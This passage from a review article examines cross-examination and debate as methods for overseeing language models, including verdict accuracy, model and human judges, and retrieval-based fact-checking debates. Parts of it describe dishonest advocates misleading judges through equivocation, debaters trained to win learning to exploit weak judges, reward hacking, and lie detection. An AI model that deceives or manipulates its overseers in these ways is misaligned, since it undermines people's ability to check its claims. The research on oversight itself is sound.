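"LM vs LM" compared cross-examination with methods that need less computation. One asked the model "Are you sure?" after it made its claim. Another told the model in advance to answer "I don't know" if it was unsure. Two more were tested only on GPT-3. One set a cut-off on the probability the model assigned to its own words, and the other used a prompt with worked examples of when to decline. Cross-examination ran either once or three times. With three runs, the claim failed if at least two examinations rejected it.

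ChatGPT did best on PopQA. With three examinations, 87.0% of the claims it rejected were false (precision) and it rejected 84.0% of the false claims (recall), for an F1 of 85.4. No method that used less computation had an F1 above 65.2. On PopQA, 54.4% of ChatGPT's claims were false, which gives the following counts per 1,000 claims.

| Method | False claims caught (of 544) | False claims missed | True claims rejected (of 456) |
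|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 194 | 350 | 54 |
| "I don't know" if unsure | 332 | 212 | 142 |
| Cross-examination, three runs | 457 | 87 | 68 |

A user who kept only the claims that survived cross-examination would have about 475, 18% of them false. That rate is much lower than 54%, but still too high for anyone who needs to rely on each claim.

The comparison needs a better baseline for its F1 scores. A rule that rejected every claim without asking any questions would have 54.4% precision and 100% recall on PopQA, for an F1 of 70.5, which is higher than both of the methods that use less compute. The table below adds this rule to GPT-3's results.

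| F1 for GPT-3 examining itself | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every claim | 33.6 | 41.0 | 66.6 | 71.9 |
| One examination, no follow-ups | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| One examination with follow-ups | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Three examinations with follow-ups | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

On LAMA and TriviaQA, where most claims were true, cross-examination was far better than blanket rejection. On PopQA, one full examination beat blanket rejection by 0.3 points. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA's claims about PopQA, three quarters of which were false, three examinations scored 82.5, below the 85.8 that blanket rejection would have scored. Blanket rejection is useless in practice because it rejects every true claim, but F1 for rejections doesn't penalise it much when most claims are false.

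The table also suggests that voting helped more than follow-up questions did. Cohen and colleagues report that removing follow-ups cut GPT-3's F1 on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3, and conclude that follow-ups are important. But the 78.0 comes from three examinations and a vote, while the 68.3 seems to come from one, since only the follow-up questions varied between the three runs. A single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5, so the follow-ups added 0.2 points and the voting added 9.5. On the other three datasets, follow-ups added between 0.4 and 3.9 points and voting between 4.2 and 5.2.

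Voting therefore accounted for much of the result here too. Three examinations with six or seven questions each required about twenty answers, and the model could have answered the original question twenty times instead. None of the comparison methods did this, so the experiment doesn't show whether the questioning was better than counting those answers.

Two scoring choices also make the results harder to interpret. First, the 9% to 15% of examinations that ended without a clear ruling counted as rejections. ChatGPT rejected about a third of its own claims across the four sets, so a sizeable part of its rejections may have been failures to decide. A verdict of "not enough evidence" would have separated these from real rejections. Second, the labels are imperfect. One claim labelled correct was that the Irish songwriter Ben Findon wrote the song "I'm in the Mood for Dancing". Under questioning,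 ChatGPT said that Findon was British and had two co-writers. The examiner rejected the claim, which seems reasonable but counted as an error.

The method worked better on claims that the models had made false on purpose. With three runs, ChatGPT rejected 93.9% of the deliberate falsehoods about PopQA questions, compared with 84.0% of its ordinary mistakes. On TriviaQA the figures were 98.6% and 80.8%. Some of the deliberate falsehoods were absurd, which must have made them easier to reject. But the principle also predicts this gap, because a model that gives a wrong answer on request may still know the right one and give it when questioned, while a model that is simply mistaken has no such knowledge.

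### Questioning tactics

Nobody told the examiners which questions to ask, so Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand, 48 by each OpenAI model, to see what the examiners did. Half of the sample had ended in a wrong verdict, so the percentages in the table don't describe a typical run.

| Tactic | How often | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the claim back into a question | About 60% | The claim gives 2001 as the release year of the first *Fast and Furious* film; the examiner asks for the year |
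| Repeating an earlier question in other words | About half | "Who wrote the screenplay for *Winner*?" in two versions |
| Checking what the claim implies | 87.5% of ChatGPT's correct detections, 70% of GPT-3's | If Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, is he known for directing films? |
| Breaking the claim into steps | About 75% for ChatGPT, 10% for GPT-3 | To check who is the second oldest of four children, the examiner asks for their birth order and ages |
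| Asking for outside evidence | About 30% | Is there any documentation that Bill Blake wrote *Cover Up*? |

Rephrasing a question tests whether the model gives the same answer twice. Checking a claim's implications and breaking it into steps are stronger tests, because they bring in facts the claim doesn't mention, which the model would also have to get wrong for a false claim to go undetected. Cohen and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT did better than GPT-3 partly because it asked more questions of this kind.

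Asking for evidence is riskier when the examinee has no sources to consult. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he had joined that year, GPT-3 named Sporting CP, the club he had left. The examiner asked for proof, and GPT-3 replied that Sporting had released official documents confirming the transfer. The examiner accepted this invented evidence and rejected the true claim.

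The examiner can also reject a true claim without asking for evidence. GPT-3 correctly said that the Statue of Freedom stands on top of the United States Capitol. Under questioning, it called the figure a statue of the goddess Freedom, then denied that people know it as the Statue of Freedom and said its name was the Statue of Liberty. This wrong answer contradicted the correct claim. In the sample, the examinee had given at least one wrong answer in 45% of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim.

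### When the wrong answers agree

The more serious failure occurs when the examiner accepts a false claim because the examinee's other answers support it. The examinee gave wrong intermediate answers in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with about 14% of those where the claim was true. Cohen and colleagues think the examinee may have learned many wrong facts that agree with one another, leaving no contradiction for the examiner to find.

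Their example is ChatGPT's claim that an octahedron has eight vertices, or corners. It has six. The examiner asked five questions and learned that an octahedron has eight triangular faces and 12 edges, which is true, and that it has eight vertices where three edges meet, which is false. It ruled the claim correct. At first sight the answers do fit together, because eight corners with three edges each, and two corners to every edge, give 12 edges. But for any solid of this kind, the number of vertices minus edges plus faces is 2, and these answers give

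$$8 - 12 + 8 = 4.$$

The examiner missed a contradiction, either because it couldn't do the mathematics needed to find it or because it didn't attempt it. A better examiner would catch this error but might not catch a wrong songwriter, since no formula connects a song's writer with its release date. If the examinee gives a wrong name and wrong details consistent with it, the examiner can reject the claim only if it has the correct information itself.

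The procedure itself may produce some of the agreement. The program shows the examinee its earlier outputs and asks it to answer questions "regarding your claim", so the examinee can fit its answers to the claim. Putting the same questions to a copy that had never seen the claim would help distinguish a settled false belief from an attempt to stay consistent.

Larger models still made stubborn errors of this kind. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models each question 16 times, once with randomness off and 15 times with it on. They called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers had the same wrong meaning. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger ones made far fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

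Tan and colleagues then tested several ways of detecting errors, scoring each by how often it ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5. A method that measures disagreement among repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. Some of this drop was inevitable, because the researchers had selected the self-consistent errors for agreement among the answers. Asking the model whether its answer was true was also less reliable on these errors, scoring 0.53 to 0.75 rather than 0.67 to 0.85, although the selection did not make that drop inevitable.

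They did not test cross-examination. Their result applies most directly to rephrased questions, which are close to asking the same question again. If the model has learned one wrong fact but the right facts around it, questions about implications might still expose the error, even when the model repeats it every time. Neither experiment shows how often this happens.

Using a different model as examiner should help if it doesn't make the same error. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. An examiner with different knowledge can object even when the examinee's answers are consistent with each other. But the verdict then depends on the examiner's own knowledge as well as on contradictions, and a user might do as well to ask the second model directly.

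### Few tests on recent models

Few published studies seem to have tested cross-examination on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later work borrows parts of the method but does not measure the accuracy of verdicts on factual claims.

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system closest to the original, built to question a model's explanations. The system breaks a question and an explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object, and looks for statements that connect. A language model turns these into a yes-or-no question with an expected answer. In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner donates items, a Sikh guest hands out flyers, and the model being questioned is asked who is giving. It explained that the Jewish guest was giving items, but then chose the Sikh guest. The system asked whether donating items implies giving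 them, because a "yes" would contradict the model's choice.

Human raters gave the top score to 45.0% of the questions from the best version of the structured system, compared with 38.3% of those a language model wrote without the intermediate steps. Both figures come from explanations of only 20 starting questions. The structured system also failed to produce a usable question 30.0% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the simpler method. Villa and colleagues used models that were already old in 2025, and they scored the quality of the questions without testing whether asking them led to better verdicts.

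*PICon* (2026) applies interrogation to agents that play a fictional person. Its questioner assumes the identity is invented and asks for more and more specifics. An agent that says it has a job must name the company, then its job title, manager, office and route to work. Each answer adds a detail that later answers must match. The method tests whether an agent can keep up a character, which it could do perfectly even if every detail were fictional.

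*Did you lie?* (2026) asks recent open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen 3.6, whether they lied in their last message. Instead of relying on the model's reply, it uses a small trained detector to read the model's internal activity as it answers yes or no. The median balanced accuracy, which weights lies and honest messages equally, was 0.82. It was 0.79 when the question was about honesty or truthfulness instead, and no wording was best for every model. The method requires access to the model's internals, and it could miss sincere mistakes because it looks for lies.

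*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (2026) comes closer to testing the principle itself. It continues a conversation from a model's first answer and tracks a measure of uncertainty taken from inside the model. In its illustrative case with Llama-3.1-8B, uncertainty spiked sharply in conversations that began with a false answer and stayed fairly steady in those that began with a true one. The paper also notes that models often contradict themselves by going along with a user who changes position. This is a problem for cross-examination because an examiner who presses hard may produce contradictions through pressure alone, as may have happened with the Capitol statue.

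### Questioning a copy of an opponent

Barnes and colleagues came to cross-examination from a different problem. In their debates between two advocates before a human judge, the dishonest side could win by using a term in two senses. Suppose it argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. If X is true in one sense but implies Y only in another sense, in which it is false, the advocate can answer each objection by switching to the sense that the objection doesn't address.

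One of their examples uses prime numbers. The dishonest advocate claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. It can reach five by counting three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", which counts 5 twice. The advocate can say that the second range includes 5 if the opponent objects that it contains only one prime, and that it excludes 5 if the opponent objects that the ranges overlap.

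Clearing up an ambiguity in front of the judge uses up space, and arguments in these debates were limited to 250 characters, so cross-examination moves the questioning out of the arguments. The honest advocate asks about something the opponent wrote earlier, in at most 200 characters. The question goes to a copy of the opponent as it was when it wrote the statement. This copy has no access to the later debate, so it can't choose the meaning that would be convenient later. In the example, the copy answered that the range meant greater than 5 and at most 10. The honest advocate could then quote that definition to attack the count of two.

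If the copies had included 5 in the range, the honest advocate would have attacked the sum instead. If different copies had given different definitions, the advocate could have shown the judge the inconsistency. The rules let the questioner ask the same question about ten times and choose which answer to quote. If the opponent's copies chose between two meanings at random, ten answers would almost certainly include both.

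That rule could also hurt an honest advocate. If its copies misstate something 10% of the time, the chance of at least one wrong answer in ten tries is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, and a dishonest opponent may quote that one. The Ronaldo and Capitol exchanges show that language models make such mistakes about things they had just stated correctly.

The scheme requires saving a copy of an advocate at each point and keeping the copies from communicating, which is easy with software but impossible with people. Each advocate must also know what the other knows, so that the honest one can predict which questions will expose its opponent. Barnes and colleagues assume this is true of their advocates, which are copies of the same model. For human debaters, they suggested substitutes such as returning to an earlier round when an answer is surprising, or having a teammate who has left the room answer the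 same question, though they had not tested the version with teammates.

In theory, cross-examination lets a judge settle much harder problems. A judge who can read only short messages can't inspect a computation in which each stage is as long as a book. But if the opponent's copies must commit to what each stage contained, the honest advocate can find which half of the computation contains the error, then which quarter, and so on down to a single step that the judge can check. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about twenty rounds. Formally, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read.

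The practical evidence is much weaker. Barnes and colleagues wrote that the technique seemed to help in their physics debates, but they did not report accuracy with and without it. They also worried that an opponent might avoid committing to anything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still presents the idea in much the same form, as a debater's right to erase the opponent's memory of the debate and ask whether a statement is true.

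A dishonest advocate can make an argument so long or tangled that the opponent knows it must contain a mistake but can't say where. Cross-examination doesn't solve this problem, because more questions only help an advocate who knows what to ask about. Elizabeth Barnes ran into the problem while playing both sides of a debate about water squirting from two pipes. She was fairly sure that an argument from the Bernoulli principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

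## Opposing advocates before an adjudicator

In a debate between opposing advocates, one agent defends a claim and another, which knows as much as the first, looks for flaws and wins by exposing them. The adjudicator only has to recognise a flaw once an advocate has pointed it out.

### From assigned sides to a verdict

One of Carro and colleagues' debates was about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s. One statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The other was that it had funded exploratory research and then changed its priorities because supersonic travel wasn't viable. According to the answer key, the first was true.

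A program assigns each statement to an advocate, in this case two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each advocate writes an opening speech without seeing the other's. The first argued that the 1973 ban had kept Concorde off profitable routes across America. The second argued that research had never produced a reliable supersonic airliner, and wrote, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The program then shows each advocate both speeches and asks for a rebuttal. After one more round of rebuttals, the judge reads all six speeches and picks a statement.

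In some experiments the advocates speak in turn, so the second can answer the first within the same round. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between speaking in turn and speaking simultaneously. Carro and colleagues avoided speaking in turn because their earlier work had found that it could favour the second speaker.

The way researchers assign sides can weaken an advocate's case. Concorde entered commercial service in 1976, three years after the ban, so the second advocate could have asked what market had existed in 1973. But the rules required each advocate to argue from a general position. The second advocate's position was that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, which a judge who had heard of Concorde could reject at once.

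### Why a lie should be harder to defend

Irving and colleagues conjecture that lying is harder than refuting a lie in their game, because a liar has to defend every part of a false case while an honest opponent needs to refute only one.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each side gives the best objection it knows, rather than listing every advantage of its choice, until one of them makes a point that the judge can assess and the other can't answer. A capable opponent would have used a better objection if one existed, so the judge can rely on one short line of argument without reading all the others.

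For a debate with one statement and one reply, let $H(q,x,y)$ equal 1 if the judge sides with Alice on question $q$ after her statement $x$ and Bob's reply $y$. Alice is certain to win only if

$$\exists x\,\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1,$$

which means that she has a statement that survives every possible reply. A consultant with no opponent has a much easier task:

$$\exists x:\; H(q,x)=1.$$

It needs only one statement that convinces the judge, and that statement can be false.

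The argument depends on three main assumptions. The first is that the advocates are evenly matched. If the honest advocate is weaker, it may not find the reply that would refute the lie. Using two copies of one model makes an even match more likely, though a model may not argue equally well for both sides.

The judge must also be able to follow the decisive point. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. The advocates narrow their dispute to a single inference about "free functors", which the judge has never heard of. The judge's prior beliefs can cause a similar problem, because the honest advocate may lose by building its case on a premise that both advocates accept but the judge rejects.

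Finally, the honest advocate must be able to expose the error before the debate ends. This may be impossible if a conclusion rests on many pieces of weak evidence, since refuting one barely weakens the conclusion, or if the opponent's argument is too tangled for anyone to find the mistake. Irving and colleagues wanted judges to reward an advocate that successfully argues that a question is too hard to settle. Most later experiments don't allow this because the judge must choose between two answers.

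Their own experiment met all three conditions. Two agents saw an image of a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small image-recognition program, saw only the pixels they revealed, one per turn. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. In debates of the same length, the honest agent won on 88.9% of the images, which required beating all nine possible lies. When the liar didn't have to name its false digit in advance, the honest agent's share fell to 74.4%, because the liar could change its answer to fit the pixels already revealed. Neither agent could lie about a pixel, but each could choose which pixels to reveal.

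### What to compare a debate with

Consultancy is debate without the opponent, so comparing the two shows how much the opponent adds. Consultancy also resembles the common method of training a model on people's approval of its answers.

Debate can outperform consultancy without helping the judge, however. Suppose a judge would be right 60% of the time without help. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time and the judge always believes it, the judge's accuracy falls to 50%. A judge who completely ignored a debate would still be right 60% of the time, so debate would score ten percentage points higher than consultancy without improving on the judge's unaided accuracy.

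### Debates about a hidden text

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported the first strong results with language models as advocates. The questions were about science-fiction stories, which the advocates could read and the judge could not. Advocates could quote from the story, and a program marked quotations that matched the text as verified. Advocates had 150 words per speech, and consultants, who argued without an opponent, had 300, so judges read at most 900 words either way.

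| Judge | Unaided | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% |

The last figure for people comes from an earlier study of a slightly harder selection of questions. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than both comparisons, and it brought people close to the accuracy of readers who had the text. Letting people question the advocates made no difference. Their confidence was also informative. In debates where they could not question the advocates, judgements made with at least 75% confidence were right 94% of the time and covered 65% of the questions. When people got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the honest advocate had argued badly, usually by choosing poor quotations.

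Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as advocates become more persuasive. They had a model write up to 16 drafts of each speech, and another model chose the one most likely to win over a judge. They then rated the advocates with the Elo system from chess, in which an advocate rated $E_1$ beats one rated $E_2$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}.$$

Each model had one rating for arguing the right answer and another for arguing the wrong one, with a 100-point lead meaning a win 64% of the time. The right-answer rating was higher, and the gap was wider for more persuasive models, so judges were more accurate when the advocates were more persuasive. In consultancy, judges became less accurate as the advocates became more persuasive, because a more persuasive advocate for the wrong answer faced no equally improved opponent.

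These results depend heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them a dishonest advocate could invent a different story without the judge knowing. The experiment also tests only one kind of advantage over the judge, which is having read something the judge has not. An advocate whose advantage is better reasoning can't prove its point with a quotation.

### Debates without a hidden text

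Kenton and colleagues tested whether the result held for other kinds of advantage. In three of their nine tasks, the advocates could read a text that the judge could not. In five others, covering mathematics, logic and general knowledge, everyone had the same information, and the ninth added images that everyone could see. The advocates were instances of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and four models of varying ability served as judges.

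Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all three kinds of task, but debate reliably improved on the unaided judge only when there was a hidden text. On those tasks, debate did not help the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and every judge did better when it could read the text directly. On the five shared-information tasks, debate helped GPT-3.5 and made no detectable difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Gemma 7B did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. More persuasive advocates made judges only slightly more accurate, mostly on the hidden-text tasks.

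In another comparison, one advocate defended the answer it would have given itself, and its opponent took the other. Judges caught far more of its wrong choices than they caught from a consultant in the same position, but they also rejected more of its right ones. On the shared-information tasks its choice was right 84% of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore

$$0.84\,a_{\text{right}} + 0.16\,a_{\text{wrong}},$$

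where the two terms are the judge's accuracy on right and wrong choices. Losing one point on the right choices cancels a gain of more than five on the wrong ones. This explains how debate could catch more errors without raising overall accuracy. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one.

These two experiments used models that are now old. They showed that debate can help when the advocates have checkable information that the judge lacks, but left it doubtful whether debate helps when the advocates' only advantage is being more capable than the judge.

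### Judges with firm beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Many people have firm beliefs about this subject, whereas most have none about the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. The judges were 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. GPT-4o played the advocates and consultants and could cite reference sources. Each judge gave an initial opinion, took part in three rounds in which they could ask questions, and then gave a final ruling. The experiment produced 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

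| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The 15.2 and 4.7 points are the gaps in accuracy between debate and consultancy after the sessions, although the abstract presents them as improvements in accuracy. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The gap was larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy. The sceptics' gap was not statistically significant, and more than half of it existed before the sessions.

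Rahman and colleagues' breakdown shows why consultancy did so badly. When their figures are combined, judges ended up right in about 84% of sessions where the consultant defended the correct answer and about 37% where it defended the wrong one. Judges who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue against it abandoned it half the time.

Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did, where they heard only one advocate. The Brier score measures the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. A judge who always said "50%" would have scored 0.25, which is better than the consultancy result.

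Rahman and colleagues then replaced the human judges with models. GPT-4o without a persona was right in 69.8% of debates, about the same as people. When each copy was given a persona made up of one participant's age, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs, accuracy rose to 78.5% if the advocates knew the persona and 77.3% if they did not. The researchers conclude that judges with such personas could help supervise advanced models.

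In consultancies, the personas raised the model's agreement with the people it was imitating from 52.2% to 64.7%. In debates, the persona judges agreed with their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, slightly less than plain GPT-4o at 67.9%. Two judges who are right 78% and 70% of the time would agree on about 61% of true-or-false claims if their errors were unrelated, so 66.1% shows little resemblance. The persona judges may be better judges, but they don't reliably predict what a particular person would decide after a debate.

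The human results apply only to COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues also tried claims about climate change, but only with model judges.

### People and models on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues instead chose subjects on which people's beliefs would be weak. They wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten developments that most people know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first said which of two general positions was true, for example that someone had built a supersonic aircraft or that no one had. About half chose correctly. Participants then answered a specific question, read a debate about it and answered again. Altogether 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment, and each judged only one session.

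Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again. Nineteen switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and four did the reverse. Among the 80 people in the consultancy version, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it, so accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Their average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than debate produced.

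This is good evidence that debate corrected more people than it misled, but its effect on final accuracy is less certain. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with 92 people, its final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about ten points either way. The group finished 8.9 points ahead of the consultancy group, but the standard error of that difference is 7.6 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. A larger share of the consultancy group also had the right general position, which makes the two groups' starting points hard to compare.

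The answer key also has problems. It marks a statement about supersonic policy as false, but the statement is partly true, because the United States funded a supersonic airliner until Congress withdrew the money in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements from reliable sources but did not have experts check them.

Irving and colleagues had suggested that a majority vote of several judges might offset individual beliefs, and Carro and colleagues found some support for this. They grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards, or 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. When other groups talked before ruling a second time, their accuracy did not improve, going from 63.0% to 62.2%.

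The models were far more accurate than the people, but most of them gained little from the debates.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Apart from the people's gain, only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. The paper's title says that weaker models do not correct their judgments through debate, but GPT-5.2 did. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, began well above chance and finished slightly below it, so the debates led it to abandon correct answers.

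The high starting scores make it hard to decide whether models could replace people. GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time before reading any of the debate, probably because the facts were in its training data. Debate is meant for questions the judge can't already answer, so GPT-5.2's 90.4% after the debate is weak evidence of how well it would judge them.

Carro and colleagues tried to remove this advantage by instructing models to hold the right or the wrong general position. This lowered their starting accuracy to between 50% and 54%. After the debates, GPT-4o reached 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.1%, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. But the instructions were both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its wrong answer may have been following the first instruction rather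 than failing to understand the argument.

Model judges are poor substitutes for human judges here, since debate did not shift them all in the same direction. Anyone who wants to use a model as a judge should first test that model on questions it gets wrong alone, and count how many of its right answers become wrong after a debate.

### Advocates who argue against their beliefs

In all these experiments, one advocate had to defend the wrong side, and models may be bad at defending what they take to be false. Carro and colleagues reported in a separate paper, *AI Debaters Are More Persuasive When Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), that an advocate's beliefs affect how well it persuades. Khan and colleagues suggest that training commercial models to be honest leaves them better at defending right answers than wrong ones.

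If models are reluctant to argue for wrong answers, the honest side's advantage in these debates may come partly from that reluctance rather than from any difficulty in lying. Khan and colleagues found that selecting consultants' most persuasive drafts helped those defending wrong answers more than those defending right ones, which also suggests that consultants defending wrong answers had been holding back. In debate, however, selection widened the honest side's lead, which is harder to explain by reluctance alone. These results don't show what would happen with an advocate willing to deceive.

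The same tendency would put the right answer at a disadvantage whenever the model is mistaken. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the wrong answer on 16% of Kenton and colleagues' shared-information questions. In debates on those questions, the advocate for the right answer was arguing against the answer the model would have given. Judges were less accurate on those questions, though Kenton and colleagues point out that the questions may just be harder.

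In Irving and colleagues' original game, both agents choose their answers and may agree, so neither is assigned to lie. In their experiment, they assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie, to test whether honesty would win. The assignment makes sense for that purpose, but the results describe debates between an honest agent and one assigned to lie, which a trained system might rarely produce.

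### Rewarding the win

The other difficulty is that an advocate is rewarded for winning, whether or not the judge ends up right. A 2018 proposal aimed to make this a strength through self-play, training copies of a model to debate each other with the judge's decision as the reward. As one copy improves, its opponent has to improve as well. Programs learned to play Go at a superhuman level this way, but the rules of Go determine the winner, whereas a debater can win by misleading the judge.

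Choosing the most persuasive of several drafts imitates such training with fewer resources. It made judges more accurate in Khan and colleagues' debates, but choosing the best of four drafts made no significant difference in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

Carro and colleagues summarise three experiments that trained the advocates. Arnesen, Rein and Michael found in 2024 that self-play improved judges' accuracy. In 2026, Wells and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge and got more accurate mathematical reasoning, but the advocates also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, also in 2026, found that training through debate led to less reward hacking than ordinary training on a model's feedback. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the trainer wanted. Training to win can therefore both improve accuracy and teach manipulation,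 and it isn't possible to tell from a rising win rate which is happening.

An advocate trying only to win has a reason to attack even a sound point, which leaves the judge with more disputes to settle. One reply is that advocates should concede valid points. *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that agents criticise each other to help the judge, and reports that this detects errors better than competitive debate.

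Concession also has risks, because an advocate that may freely revise its position can retreat each time its opponent catches it. In Irving and colleagues' game, an agent that switches to a new answer mid-debate has admitted defeat. Their experiment with digits shows the value of this rule, since liars did much better when they could change their story.

Honest agents may also concede too easily. After some of their debates, Carro and colleagues had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss the verdict, two holding one general position and the third holding the other. A lone dissenter told to hold the correct position gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, while one told to hold the wrong position switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. Requiring the three to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. These agents were judges with artificial beliefs, so the figures may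 not apply to advocates, but they suggest that willingness to concede doesn't by itself make a correct verdict more likely.

But an advocate can concede a point without giving up its side. In the supersonic debate, the second advocate could have granted that Concorde flew and still argued that no market had existed in 1973. The judge would then have had one question to settle instead of two.

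## Debates that draw on retrieved evidence

Suppose the advocates in the supersonic debate had agreed that the verdict depended on whether a market existed in 1973. The judge would then have needed facts, such as how many supersonic aircraft the airlines had on order that year. If neither advocate knew the number, more argument would not have produced it. Agents can draw new conclusions from the facts they have, or point out a fact that another agent overlooked, but they can only guess at a fact that none of them has.

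Fact-checking systems therefore add a search. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the claim and puts them in the model's prompt. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how one such system checked the claim that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. The search found a recent source that gave 52% and an older one that gave 36% for 2008. The model relied on the older figure and rejected the claim. An opposing advocate could have pointed out the date, but only because the search had also found the newer source.

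### Better arguments or better documents

In DebateCV, a system built by He and colleagues, two debaters read the same documents, and one argues that the claim is true while the other argues that it is false. The debaters cannot search for anything themselves. A moderator summarises each round, ends the debate when the arguments start to repeat, and gives the verdict.

The test used 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. The agents received the documents that the human fact-checkers had used, documents from an automatic search, or no documents. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o-mini, and the larger GPT-4o gave the verdicts. The table shows accuracy before any special training.

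| Method | Fact-checkers' documents | Automatic search | No documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 64.2% | 52.2% | 34.4% |
| Majority of three agents | 71.2% | 54.4% | 47.6% |
| Two agents cooperating | 75.2% | 57.0% | 40.6% |
| Debate | 75.8% | 57.4% | 41.6% |

Debate outperformed the majority vote when the agents had documents to argue about, but did worse when they had none. Replacing the automatic search results with the fact-checkers' documents raised debate's accuracy by 18.4 points, more than any change of method did under the same conditions. Two cooperating agents came within a point of debate throughout, so the benefit may come from having a second agent work through the documents rather than from having it argue the opposite side.

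The paper's main result comes from a smaller moderator, Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 3,068 debates. Debate with this moderator scored 83.4% with the fact-checkers' documents and 72.0% with the automatic search, compared with 80.4% and 70.2% for a single fine-tuned model. But the moderator was trained first on debates it had judged correctly, and then to favor corrected verdicts over its own mistakes. The single model had no equivalent of the second stage. After only the first stage, debate scored 81.2% and 67.2%, so the extra training may explain much of the lead.

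### One claim in PROClaim

*Courtroom-Style Multi-Agent Debate with Progressive RAG and Role-Switching for Controversial Claim Verification* (Chowdhury, Beg and colleagues, 2026) describes PROClaim, a system that treats each claim as a court case and lets the advocates request new documents while they argue. One of the paper's examples is the false claim that heart muscle cell damage is not an associated condition among hospitalised COVID-19 patients.

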